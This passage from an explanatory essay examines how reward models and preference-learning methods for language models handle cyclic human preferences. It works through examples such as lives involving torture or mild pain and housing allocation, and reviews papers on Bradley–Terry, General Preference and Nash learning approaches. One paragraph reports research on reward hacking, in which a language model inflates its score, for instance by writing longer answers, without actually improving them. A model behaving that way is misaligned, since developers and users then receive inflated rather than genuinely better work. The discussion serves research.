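| Kemeny, all ten pairs sampled equally | P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 | P5 over P1 | Mild pain adds up without limit |

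A match in the table means only that the rankings agree. Norcross gives reasons for ranking a life like P1 first, whereas the Bradley–Terry model ranks P1 first in the second row because the developer seldom asked about the endpoint pair. The tie between the Kemeny rankings comes from four equal percentages, not from vagueness, though it resembles Thomas's claim that the line between severe and mild pain has no definite place.

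Kemeny rankings are also hard to compute. Five options have 120 possible rankings, and ten have more than 3.6 million. No known efficient method always finds the best ranking for long lists.

### Separating the scores from the cycle

Besides looking for a ranking, a developer can measure how much of the data no ranking explains. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) does this with the Hodge decomposition, which splits pairwise preferences into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic component that runs in loops. The mathematics is like separating a flow of water into a downhill current and a whirlpool.

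For the five lives, the log-odds are 1.39 for each of the four adjacent judgments and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, for the endpoint judgment. They add up to 7.74 around the loop. Score differences would add up to zero, so the whole 7.74 belongs to the cycle. Because the five pairs are sampled equally, it is divided equally among them, giving 1.55 each. Subtracting 1.55 from each pair's log-odds leaves the part that scores can reproduce.

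| Judgment | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 over P2 | 1.39 | −0.16 | 1.55 |
| P2 over P3 | 1.39 | −0.16 | 1.55 |
| P3 over P4 | 1.39 | −0.16 | 1.55 |
| P4 over P5 | 1.39 | −0.16 | 1.55 |
| P5 over P1 | 2.20 | +0.65 | 1.55 |

The score part puts the lives in the same order as the equally sampled Bradley–Terry model, with P5 first and P1 last. Its gaps are larger, −0.16 rather than −0.08, because the method minimises squared errors in the log-odds instead of the Bradley–Terry loss. When the data contain many overlapping loops, dividing the total equally no longer works, so Jiang and colleagues find the scores with a standard least-squares calculation.

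The cyclic part is much larger than the score part. Jiang and colleagues square the values, add them up and calculate the cyclic part's share of the total, which they call the cyclicity ratio. The ratio is about 96 per cent in this example, so the ranking accounts for only about 4 per cent of the pattern in people's choices. In the example with A, B and C, the ratio is 100 per cent.

The scores alone would not show that the original group's preferences form a cycle. Imagine a second group of people, 48 per cent of whom choose the first life in each adjacent pair and 58 per cent of whom choose P5 over P1. Their preferences are slight and fit a ranking. A Bradley–Terry model would learn the same scores from them as from the original group, whose preferences are strong and cyclic. The residual, the part of the preferences that the scores don't explain, is close to zero for the second group and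 very large for the original one. Jiang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the residual alongside any ranking as a "certificate of reliability".

When the developer samples the endpoint pair less often, more of the misfit falls on that pair. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures intransitivity on each pair as a residual, the true log-odds minus the Bradley–Terry prediction. With equal sampling, the residual is 1.47 on each adjacent pair and 1.88 on the endpoint pair. When the endpoint pair appears a tenth as often, the residuals are 0.48 and 5.83. In both cases they add up to 7.74 around the loop because the scores cancel, so changing the sampling can move the misfit between pairs but cannot reduce the total.

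A residual can also be positive when the choices fit a ranking. The hurried housing officer, who picks correctly 80 per cent of the time on every pair, has a cyclicity ratio of about 11 per cent. Bradley–Terry scores would imply that she makes fewer mistakes on the Carters and the Allens, who are two places apart in her ranking, than on neighbouring families. She doesn't, so the scores put the families in the right order but cannot match her choices exactly. A developer who finds a residual therefore has to check whether the majorities form a cycle.

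Even a residual of zero can hide a cycle. If the developer never asks for a comparison of P5 with P1, the four adjacent pairs form an open chain, and scores can match them perfectly. The model would then predict that 99.6 per cent of people prefer the year of torture to 81 years of mild discomfort, and nothing in its training data would contradict this.

Checking groups of three options can also miss a cycle. In the five-pair dataset, no three lives have all been compared with one another, so the inconsistency appears only around the whole loop. Jiang and colleagues call this harmonic inconsistency and distinguish it from the local kind that appears within triples. If the developer compares all ten pairs and finds no ties, any cycle will include a cycle of three. Under the eight-point rule, for example, P1 is better than P3, P3 is better than P5, and P5 is better than P1.

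Local inconsistencies can also show which parts of a ranking to distrust. Jiang and colleagues tested their method on Netflix ratings of six films. The two most inconsistent triples both included *Witness* and *October Sky*, and different ways of combining the ratings put those two films in different orders. The rest of the ranking was much more stable.

Jiang and colleagues point out that cycles are not just noise, since even one person can produce them by judging options on several criteria, as the housing officer does. When the cyclic component is large, they see no reason to consider the ranking more informative about the data than the cycle. But the decomposition cannot show whether the cycle reflects what people value or a systematic error, such as ignoring small differences.

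### When a reward model can represent a group

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, ask when a reward model could represent a group's preferences. They require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. The size of the difference doesn't matter, and the model need not use the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that, if no pair is tied, such scores exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle.

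This is close to the standard result that numbers can represent a finite set of comparisons only if they form a ranking. The result guarantees that suitable scores exist for a ranking, but not that training will find them. Suppose 51 per cent of people prefer A to B, 51 per cent prefer A to C, and 99 per cent prefer B to C. The majorities form the ranking A, B, C, so suitable scores exist. But a Bradley–Terry model trained equally on all three pairs would rank B first, because B beats C far more often than A does. It would predict that only 33 per cent prefer A to B.

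Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. With at least three labelers and n responses to the same prompt, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that do not depend on n. A language model can write an enormous number of responses to most prompts, so they conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences.

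Suppose three labelers each rank all the responses at random, with every ranking equally likely. For any three responses, the chance that the majorities form a cycle is 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate groups of three, and the chance that at least one group forms a cycle is about 44 per cent. With 300 responses, it is more than 99 per cent. The true chances for 30 and 300 responses are higher, because these figures leave out overlapping groups.

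The theorem assumes that each labeler has a strict ranking of all the responses, independent of the other labelers' rankings. In the first version, every ranking is equally likely, which would mean that people have no shared tendency to prefer good answers to bad ones. The second, more realistic version gives each response a positive weight. A labeler fills each place in her ranking by drawing from the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. The weights must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows, so no response can become overwhelmingly more popular than another.

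Even in the second version, the cycles come from asking a limited number of people. *Rank Centrality* (2012) notes that this way of generating rankings produces exactly the Bradley–Terry probabilities for each pair. If three responses have weights of 3, 2 and 1, then 60 per cent of the population prefer the first to the second, 67 per cent the second to the third, and 75 per cent the first to the third. These preferences contain no cycle, so a single-score model can represent them perfectly. But three labelers drawn at random from this population will produce a majority cycle about 3 per cent of the time. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, asking enough people would make such cycles disappear.

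The theorem also doesn't measure how much a cycle matters. One cycle among hundreds of responses rules out a perfect reward model, even if it involves three mediocre answers that people find almost equally good. The group may still have a clear favourite, as it did in the health-care experiment.

Liu and colleagues assume that every labeler has a ranking, so their probability results concern pooled preferences and do not measure how often an individual's judgments form a cycle. The invented percentages for the five lives could not come from such labelers. Any ranking agrees with at most four of the five judgments, so if everyone had a ranking, the percentages could add up to at most 400, but they add up to 410. In a population with these preferences, some people must make all five judgments themselves, and asking more people would not remove the cycle.

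## Models that represent cycles and what they recommend

A preference model can represent a cycle if it gives each option more than one number. Researchers have built such models for training language models, and these can reproduce all five judgments about the lives P1 to P5. A developer still needs a rule for choosing an option, because reproducing a cycle doesn't pick one out. The main proposed rules choose at random, and for the five lives they recommend the year of torture between 20 and 30 per cent of the time.

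### Options as points on a circle

The most direct approach is to train a model that takes two answers as input and predicts which one people will choose. Its prediction for one pair doesn't constrain its predictions for others, so it can represent cycles. But it has to process every pair, which takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 answers, and its prediction may change with the order of the two answers.

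Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose the General Preference Model, which avoids both problems. It reads each answer once and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers. In the simplest version each vector has two numbers. If option A has the vector (a, b) and option B has the vector (c, d), the score for A over B is

$$s(A \text{ over } B) = ad - bc$$

Swapping the options gives cb − da, the same number with the opposite sign, so the formula is called skew-symmetric. The model turns the score into a probability with the formula that the Bradley–Terry model applies to the difference between two scores. If it predicts that 80 per cent of people choose A over B, it must also predict that 20 per cent choose B over A, regardless of the order of the options.

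If we draw each vector as a point and all the points lie on a circle of radius 1, the score for A over B is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. The sine is positive between 0 and 180 degrees, so each option beats every option less than half a turn ahead of it. A chain of options, each beating the next, can therefore go all the way round the circle and back to the start.

The five lives fit on the circle 72 degrees apart, in order from P1 at 0 degrees to P5 at 288. If we multiply every sine by 1.46, the model predicts 80 per cent for each of the five judgments.

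| Pairs | Angle | Sine | Predicted share choosing the first life |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 over P2, P2 over P3, P3 over P4, P4 over P5, P5 over P1 | 72° | 0.95 | 80% |
| P1 over P3, P2 over P4, P3 over P5, P4 over P1, P5 over P2 | 144° | 0.59 | 70% |

In the earlier example, 90 per cent of people chose P5 over P1. Moving P1, P3 and P5 out to about 1.6 times as far from the centre as P2 and P4 would match that figure too.

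The second row of the table contains predictions about pairs that nobody has judged. The model predicts that most people choose P1, the year of torture, over nine years of pain at intensity 6, but that most choose 27 years of pain at intensity 4 over P1. These predictions depend on how the points are arranged. If the lives go round the circle in the order P1, P4, P2, P5, P3, the model still predicts 80 per cent for each of the original five judgments, but it reverses every prediction in the second row. For example, it predicts that 90 per cent choose P3 over P1, instead of 30 per cent. A developer who collects only the five original comparisons has no evidence about which arrangement is right.

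Longer vectors can represent more complicated patterns. The model treats a vector of six numbers as one point on each of three planes and adds the scores from the planes, with weights that depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of options, long enough vectors can reproduce any set of pairwise scores. A vector with twice as many numbers as there are options is always long enough, but developers use far shorter ones in practice.

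The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), so the formula gives r_A − r_B, the difference between two scores. All the points then lie on a straight line that misses the centre, so no series of options can go round the centre. When Zhang and colleagues tested both models on sets of cyclic preferences, theirs was almost always right, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than guessing.

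### Adding a score to the cycle

Suppose we add a sixth life, P0, with no pain. Everyone would choose it over each of the other five. But on a single circle, P0 beats only the lives less than half a turn ahead of it, and the five lives are spread all the way round. Wherever we put P0, it beats at most three of them, so the model must predict that most people would choose some painful life over a painless one.

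Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that this happens with any cycle if the vectors have only two numbers. With four numbers, the model can represent P0 correctly. It can represent the cycle on the first plane by putting the five lives round a circle and P0 at the centre, where P0 scores zero against everything. It can represent P0 beating all five lives on the second plane by putting them at one point and P0 a quarter-turn behind them.

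They also claim that, for any fixed length of vector, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent an option that beats all the members. Their proof doesn't quite establish this, because it assumes that the members of the cycle sit at the same angles on every plane. A model in training could instead move them to a single point on one plane, as in the example with P0. The proof does show that a model can use all its planes to represent a cycle and then be unable to represent an obvious winner.

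Their solution is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model, which gives each option an ordinary score as well as a vector:

$$s(A \text{ over } B) = (r_A - r_B) + \text{cyclic score}(A, B)$$

This resembles the Hodge decomposition, except that the model learns both parts during training. Because every vector has length 1, the cyclic score is limited in size, and a large enough lead in the ordinary score will outweigh it. In the five-life example, the cyclic score is never more than 1.46. If P0's ordinary score is 6 points above the others, the model predicts that at least about 99 per cent of people choose P0 over each of them, and the other five lives can still form their cycle.

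Huang and colleagues tested this on constructed data. They used a dataset with four answers per prompt, each rated separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. They picked three answers that each beat another on a different quality, labelled the preferences as a cycle, and added a fourth answer that beat all three. Three of the six pairs include this winner, and the other three form the cycle. The models first learned to recognise the winner, which raised their accuracy from about 50 to 75 per cent, and then learned the cycle, except for a General Preference Model with only two numbers per answer, which failed to learn it. The hybrid model recognised the winner sooner than a General Preference Model with four numbers per answer and was more accurate in the end.

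They also trained the models on an existing preference dataset and tested them on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a model picks out good answers from sets of four. The table gives the preference models' average accuracy over six subject areas when built on a small language model and on a larger one.

| Preference model | Numbers per answer | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | 55.93% | 70.10% |
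| General Preference | 2 | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference | 4 | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 2 + 1 | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 4 + 1 | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best hybrid model beats the best alternative by 1.23 points on the small language model and by 0.85 on the larger one. Neither version of the General Preference Model beats the Bradley–Terry model on the larger language model, although both versions can represent cycles and Bradley–Terry can't.

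### Whether the gains come from cycles

A better result on RewardBench 2 doesn't show that people's preferences contain cycles. The benchmark sorts answers into valid and invalid ones, so its labels contain no cycles. A single-score model could in principle get every question right by scoring valid answers above invalid ones. If a more flexible model does better, it may have learned the same ranking more accurately.

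Other details of the experiment support this explanation. One component of the hybrid model adjusts the strength of the cyclic part for each prompt. Removing it from the best small model lowers the average by 1.14 points, to 56.49 per cent, almost level with the General Preference Model. But removing it from the 4 + 1 version of the larger model raises the average to 71.04 per cent, and letting the vectors vary in length raises it to 71.25, higher than any complete version. Design choices that have little to do with cycles therefore change the results about as much as the cyclic part does.

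Huang and colleagues emphasize the questions with several equally valid answers, where the hybrid model also came first. The percentages they report for these questions are consistent with a set of 102. If there were 102, the hybrid model beat the next best model by one question for both language models. Equally good answers also don't require a cyclic model, since a single-score model can give them equal scores.

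The cyclic part of the trained model also isn't purely cyclic. It would contain no ranking only if its vectors averaged zero, so that no option did better than another overall. In the best small model, their average is about (0.13, −0.51), more than half as long as a single vector. Huang and colleagues accept that this part may have learned some of the ranking.

When they used the preference models to train a language model, they got their best results by giving less weight to the cyclic part. Their training method favors the ordinary scores at first and gradually evens out the weights of the two parts. With the setting they chose, the cyclic part has no weight in the first round and still only about a quarter of the scores' weight by the third. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which another language model judges the answers, the peak win rate was 1.75 points higher with this schedule than with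 equal weights throughout.

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, give results from the same test that suggest a different explanation. They list four matched comparisons, covering two training methods and two sizes of preference model. In all four, language models trained with a General Preference Model won more often than those trained with a Bradley–Terry model, but also wrote longer answers. After the test corrected for length, the models trained with a General Preference Model did worse in all four, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. So at least some of their apparent advantage came from writing longer answers.

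All these tests measure the quality of answers to general requests. None of them includes comparisons between torture and mild discomfort, or between patients in one group and patients in another. They also don't measure how often people's preferences over answers form cycles. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same people repeatedly about all three pairs in many groups of three answers. Liu and colleagues instead give a theoretical figure: of all the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers, about 6 per cent produce a majority cycle. This suggests that cycles need not be rare, but real opinions aren't spread evenly over the possibilities.

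### The cost in data

If preferences do follow scores, a model that allows for cycles needs more data to learn them. A single-score model can use a comparison of A with C to improve its prediction for A and B, because both comparisons depend on A's score, but a model that learns each pair separately can't.

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, illustrate the drawback with a simplified example. They assume that the share of people who choose one response over another is 50 per cent plus the difference between the two responses' scores, and that the developer collects the same number of judgments on every pair. One method estimates each pair's percentage from that pair's judgments alone. The other estimates a score for each response from all the comparisons it appears in, then calculates the percentages from the scores. For each method, Formenti and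 colleagues derive a limit that the largest error on any pair will probably not exceed. With many responses, the limit for the first method is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of responses.

With 100 judgments per pair and 95 per cent confidence, their formulas give these limits:

| Responses | Each pair learned separately | Scores learned from all pairs |
|---|---|---|
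| 5 | 17 percentage points | 13 percentage points |
| 100 | 25 percentage points | 4 percentage points |

These are upper limits, so the actual errors could be smaller and closer together. The General Preference Model should also waste less data than the first method, because each answer's vector affects all of its comparisons. The size of this advantage depends on the number of dimensions in the vectors, since vectors with more dimensions can fit more noise.

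The comparison reverses if preferences are strongly cyclic. For example, the 32-point errors that the equally sampled Bradley–Terry model makes on the five lives would not shrink with more data. A developer therefore has to weigh an error that shrinks as she collects more judgments against one that doesn't, and the choice depends on how cyclic the preferences are.

### Choosing a policy that no rival beats

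Suppose a developer has a model that represents all five judgments correctly. Every life loses to at least one other, so she can't tell the language model to recommend the one that beats the rest. Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, looks for the best policy instead of the best option. A policy here is a set of probabilities for recommending each option. One policy beats another if people prefer its recommendation more than half the time when each policy recommends an option at random according to its probabilities. The method looks for the policy that does best against its toughest rival:

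$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ over } \pi')$$

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. No rival policy beats it, although some may tie with it.

In a cycle where 80 per cent of people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, a policy that always recommends A loses to one that always recommends C. A policy that recommends each option a third of the time does better. Against a rival that always recommends A, it ties when it recommends A, wins 20 per cent of the time when it recommends B, and wins 80 per cent of the time when it recommends C, for an average of 50 per cent. The same is true against rivals that always recommend B or C. No rival can do better than tie with this equal mix, so it is the equilibrium.

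The same applies to the five lives at equal intervals on the circle. Each life beats two others and loses to two by the same margins. In equilibrium, the policy therefore recommends each life 20 per cent of the time, including the one with a year of torture.

Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, the method recommends a single option every time, rather than choosing at random, if and only if a majority prefers that option to each of the others. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them with 53, 52 and 51 per cent of the vote. The method always recommends the fourth, despite its narrow wins. In the health-care experiment, it would always recommend treating the smallest and sickest group, which beat each of the other four.

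Such a winner may be rare when there are many responses. Under the random-ranking assumptions that Liu and colleagues used to show that cycles are almost certain, the chance that a winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses grows. With three labelers, the chance is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many responses would make a winner about a tenth as likely.

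### The case for randomising and the objection to it

Liu and colleagues see randomising as an advantage because it preserves minority preferences. A language model trained hard enough on single scores will tend to give only the highest-scoring answer, even when many people would have preferred another. On a question of opinion, a model that varies its answers may represent a divided public better than one that always sides with the same group.

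Randomising can also be fair. By the housing officer's own judgments, none of the three families has a better claim than both of the others. A lottery gives each family a one-third chance, and many people already accept lotteries for allocating something that can't be divided.

Neither argument applies well to the five lives. Only one person will live the life the policy picks, so there are no competing claims to balance. A 20 per cent chance of torture doesn't give anyone else a better chance of something good. Handfield objected to picking at random from a cycle because it might lead to torture. The equilibrium has the same fault, even though the developer calculated its probabilities.

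The equal mix also depends on the symmetry of the circle. Suppose people follow the eight-point rule on all ten pairs. In nine of them, 80 per cent choose the life with less total pain, and in the tenth, 90 per cent choose P5 over P1. Nash learning then recommends P1 30 per cent of the time, P2 40 per cent and P5 30 per cent, and never P3 or P4. The person has a 70 per cent chance of either a year of torture or three years of pain at intensity 8.

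Stronger opposition to torture barely changes this. If everyone chose P5 over P1, instead of 90 per cent, the probability of P1 would fall only to 27 per cent. The probability of P5 would also fall to 27 per cent, and that of P2 would rise to 45 per cent. Because P5 would now beat P1 by more, a policy that always recommended P5 would beat the old equilibrium policy, and the new one has to recommend P2 more often to prevent that. In a three-way cycle, a bigger win for one option over another therefore makes the third option more likely.

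The method also assumes that people's preferences between lotteries follow from averaging their preferences between the outcomes, which nobody has tested by asking them. The original policy recommends P1, P2 and P5 with probabilities of 30, 40 and 30 per cent. When it picks P1, 10 per cent of people prefer its choice to P5. When it picks P2, 80 per cent do, and when it picks P5 the options are identical, which counts as 50 per cent. The weighted average is 50 per cent, so Nash learning treats the lottery as no worse than always recommending P5. But given a direct choice between 81 years of mild discomfort and a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of torture, people might overwhelmingly choose the discomfort. The average counts how many people prefer each result, without measuring how much worse torture is.

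A developer could rule out torture before calculating the policy. That would leave P2, three years of pain at intensity 8, as the winner, as Rachels's similar suggestion does. She could rule out P2 as well, but the result would then depend mostly on her own moral judgments.

### Following preferences step by step

Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, doubt that Nash learning has the right objective. It optimizes against the worst possible rival, which makes sense in rock-paper-scissors, but a language model answering a request has no opponent. They suggest starting with one answer and repeatedly moving to another, favoring answers that people prefer to the current one. The chance of moving to an answer is proportional to the original language model's probability of giving it, multiplied by the exponential of its score against the current answer.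 After many moves, the share of time spent on each answer stabilizes, and the final policy uses those shares as its probabilities.

This is a random version of the housing officer who switches to a better allocation whenever she sees one. She never stops switching, but we can work out what fraction of the time she would hold each allocation. With equal intervals on the circle, the fraction for each of the five lives is again one fifth.

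Koriyama and Liang prove that the step-by-step method and Nash learning nearly agree when the preferences are close to a ranking. Both methods then give roughly the same policy as single-score training, with a small correction for the cyclic part. They also show that two rounds of either method capture most of this correction. The preferences among the five lives are far from a ranking, so the methods differ more. The table shows their results when the preferences follow the eight-point rule on all ten pairs. These results assume the original language model was equally likely to recommend each life, and the first two rows include the same penalty for departing from that starting point.

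| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single scores, from each life's average log-odds | 27% | 32% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| Nash learning with a penalty | 29% | 27% | 15% | 11% | 19% |
| Step-by-step method | 27% | 22% | 14% | 11% | 26% |
| Nash learning without a penalty | 30% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

The percentages are rounded. The methods that represent the cycle recommend P5 more often than the single scores do, because they account for its clear win over P1. But none of them makes torture less likely than the single scores do, and the step-by-step method recommends torture more often than any other life. Most people choose P1 over P2, P3 and P4, so the step-by-step method keeps returning to P1 before moving on to P5.

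Umer and colleagues use the General Preference Model mainly to prevent reward hacking, in which a language model learns to raise its score without giving better answers. They think a single score makes this easy, because the language model can exploit whichever quality affects the score most, such as length. In their method, the language model writes eight answers to a prompt, and each answer's average score against the other seven is calculated separately on each plane of the preference model. The method then rescales the averages so that no plane dominates, and adds them up to decide which answers to make more likely. If one plane starts to account for too much of the variation during training, the method reduces that plane's weight.

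When both started from the same language model, this method reached a length-corrected win rate of 56.5 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, and a similar method that used Bradley–Terry scores reached 41.9 per cent. Umer and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping several dimensions of quality apart. Keeping them apart is different from representing cycles, and their method discards a pure cycle. If a group of answers contained each of the five lives once, at equal intervals on the circle, each life's wins and losses would average to zero, so those comparisons would not change how often the language model recommends torture.

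## When forcing a ranking corrects moral judgments and when it distorts them

A single-score model trained on cyclic judgments contradicts some of them. A developer could defend this as a correction. If a surveyor measures the three angles of a triangular field and they add up to 181 degrees, she attributes the extra degree to measurement error and adjusts her readings until they add up to 180.

The developer's defence has three premises:

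1. The outcomes have a true ranking.
2. People's judgments form a cycle because some of the judgments are mistaken.
3. Fitting scores to the judgments removes the mistakes and keeps the sound judgments.

If all three are true, the model's ranking is closer to the truth than the judgments it learned from. But even the surveyor has trouble with the last step. Geometry shows that at least one reading is wrong, but not which one. Suppose she measured two angles correctly and overestimated the other by one degree. If she subtracts a third of a degree from each angle, she makes two accurate readings wrong.

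### Whether there is a true ranking

A ranking has to be complete as well as transitive, so proving that "better than" is transitive would not establish the first premise. Many people who doubt that "better than" can run in cycles also doubt that it ranks everything. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible*, thinks many comparisons have no right answer and calls ranking "a luxury, occasionally available".

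Suppose that two pairs of the five lives are incommensurable: P2 and P3, and P4 and P5. As an earlier section showed, one life is then better than the other in only four of the ten pairs. A single-score model still gives every life a number, which implies a comparison for each of the other six pairs, and all six comparisons are false.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised a broader version of this objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argued that scores ignore the possibility that human values are incommensurable, and that developers should align an AI system with standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people affected. Values would still conflict, but if a housing office agreed that need always comes before waiting time, it would settle the officer's cycle by an open decision rather than as a side effect of fitting scores.

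### Independent and shared mistakes

Suppose there is a true ranking of the Allens, the Baileys and the Carters, and that each housing officer has an 80 per cent chance of judging any pair correctly. One officer gets all three pairs right about 51 per cent of the time. If 25 officers judge independently, the majority is right about a given pair more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A single-score model trained on an equal number of their choices for each pair would very probably also rank the families correctly. In this case all three premises hold, and the model does better than almost any individual officer.

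The calculation depends on the officers making different mistakes. Suppose a badly designed form misleads all of them about one pair, so that each has only a 20 per cent chance of judging it correctly. The majority of the 25 will then be wrong about that pair more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and asking a thousand officers would make the wrong answer look even more certain.

A shared mistake doesn't always produce a cycle. If the form misleads officers about the families at the top and bottom of the true ranking, the majorities form a cycle, and the developer knows that something is wrong. But if it misleads them about two neighbouring families, the majorities form a consistent ranking with those two swapped, and the developer can't detect the error from the choices alone.

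The health-care experiment gives a real example, since most people chose A over B although none of the standard theories of distributive justice supports that choice. If a developer collected only the four comparisons between neighbouring groups, a single-score model could match them all exactly, but it would predict that roughly half of people choose A over E, when only 23 per cent did. Asking people to compare A and E directly would help, because the difference in health is then too large to overlook, but collecting more answers to the same four questions would not.

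A developer might instead try to identify the weakest judgment in each cycle. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* recommends that someone with inconsistent beliefs ask which one she can most readily give up. Similarly, a developer could ask people how sure they are of each judgment and give more weight to the confident ones. Standard training doesn't do this, because it weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. But confidence is an imperfect guide, because people can be sure of a mistake that everyone around them also makes.

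### Whether noisy intuitions could reveal a real cycle

The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the post that quotes Cowen, argues that we should attribute apparent cycles to error even if some cycles of value are real. He compares moral intuition to watching clouds for alien spaceships. If one observer in a million mistakenly thinks she sees a spaceship, and one in a billion really sees one, we couldn't conclude from the reports that real ones exist. Moral intuitions are also unreliable, since they vary with culture, the person and the wording of the question. Most of them fit a ranking, so Hanson infers that moral truth mostly does too, and that error is the best explanation when a particular set of intuitions forms a cycle.

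A hypothetical example shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose that one in every thousand groups of three options forms a real cycle, and that a person judges each pair correctly 80 per cent of the time. She will report a cycle in 16 per cent of the groups that have a true ranking and in 52 per cent of those that form a real cycle. But true rankings are so much more common that only about 0.3 per cent of the cycles she reports are real.

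With the same numbers, the argument fails when a cycle appears in the majority judgments of enough independent people. With 25 people, the probability that the cycle is real rises to about 73 per cent, because independent errors rarely make the majority wrong. Hanson allows for this when he says that enough data could reveal the spaceships.

Spectrum judgments seem to have this kind of support, since almost everyone Temkin has asked gave the same answers to his two questions. If one of those answers is wrong, people must share the mistake, so noise can't explain it. Hanson could reply that shared mistakes are also more common than cycles of value. That is plausible, but it is a different argument, and it needs an account of the mistake. Norcross suggests that people can't grasp huge durations, and Voorhoeve and colleagues suggest that people ignore small differences.

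Hanson also claims that if random people compared random charities, foods or films, transitive preferences with some errors would explain the cycles well. He cites no study, though Regenwetter and colleagues' reanalysis of choices between gambles lends his claim some support. But philosophers choose the options in a spectrum argument because small steps add up to a large difference, so we can learn little about those options from a low rate of cycles among random charities.

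### What a ranking does to four kinds of cycle

A cycle in moral judgments can come from noise, a heuristic that many people share, incommensurable options, or value that depends on which options are being compared. Forcing a ranking has a different effect in each case.

| Source of the cycle | What a forced ranking fixes | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Random slips, given enough data | Little, if the sampling is balanced |
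| Shared heuristic | The inconsistency | The sound judgment, if the model overrules that one and keeps the mistake |
| Incommensurability | The appearance that people hold cyclic views | The fact that neither option is better |
| Comparison-dependent value | Nothing that was wrong, though the system gets a usable order | At least one correct judgment |

Noise is the easiest source to identify, because most accidental cycles disappear when the same people answer each question many times.

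To detect incommensurability, researchers first have to let people decline to choose. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, points out that systems with this option usually treat an undecided answer as no information, or as a sign that the two options are nearly equal. He thinks some people are instead torn between aims they can't trade off against each other. A small improvement to one option, like the higher salary in the choice between law and the clarinet, can distinguish these cases. If taking a month of pain away from P2 doesn't make someone choose it over P3, she didn't consider the two equal.

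It is much harder to distinguish a shared heuristic from value that depends on the comparison, because both can produce the same choices. In Knapp's everyday example, many people think it can be better to be a little less than straightforward to spare a friend embarrassment, but they object to an outright lie. A language model faces this choice when someone asks what it thinks of her poem. Given a series of answers, each slightly kinder and slightly less candid than the last, people might approve of every step and still prefer the candid answer at the start to the lie at the end. Perhaps they overlooked the small losses of candour, or perhaps a small loss matters less than kindness and a large one matters more.

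Researchers could get some evidence of whether inattention causes the cycle by marking the exact differences between neighbouring answers, or by printing the patients' health in the same large type as the number of patients. If people then change their judgments and prefer the new ones, they were probably overlooking something. If they notice every difference and still keep the cycle, inattention can't explain it, although they could be making some other mistake.

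Where value might depend on which other options are available, researchers could add an option and see whether people judge the original pair differently. A change alone would be weak evidence of this dependence, since Hao and Lewis found that adding even a plainly inferior rescue plan can reverse some people's choices. People would also have to give a reason why the extra option matters. Evidence of this kind is scarce in population ethics, where the mere addition cases arise. Caviola and colleagues studied people's intuitions about populations, and David Reinstein, in his introduction to two evaluations of their study, describes it as among the first empirical papers on the subject and says it needs further follow-up.

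### Whether people accept the correction

If someone sees that her judgments form a cycle and decides that one of them was wrong, a model that overrules that judgment does what she would want. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people react this way to their own inconsistent choices about money. Their main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University.

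Participants first decided whether to let various rules choose for them. Under the transitivity rule, someone who picked lottery A over B and B over C would get A instead of C. Under an opposite rule she would get C, making her choices cyclic. If she turned a rule down, she made the choice herself. Any of these decisions could determine her payment, so she had a reason to accept only rules she wanted. The transitivity rule was accepted by 83 per cent of participants and the opposite rule by 11 per cent.

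Everyone then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Among those who had accepted the transitivity rule, 43 per cent broke it at least once. The experimenters showed each participant the rule beside the choices that conflicted with it. Participants could then change their choices, give up the rule, do both or change neither.

| Response to the conflict | Transitivity rule (41 violations) | Opposite rule (22 violations) |
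|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Gave up the rule | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed choices but stayed inconsistent | 12% | 27% |

The contrast between the columns makes it unlikely that participants were simply obeying whatever rule they had picked. But the numbers are small, and one person could account for several violations. The original tests had treated each violation as independent, so Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. They found that participants fitted their choices to the standard rule significantly more often than to its opposite for only two of the six rules of rational choice that Nielsen and Rehbeck had studied. These were transitivity and the rule that removing an option a person didn't choose should not change what she picks from the rest.

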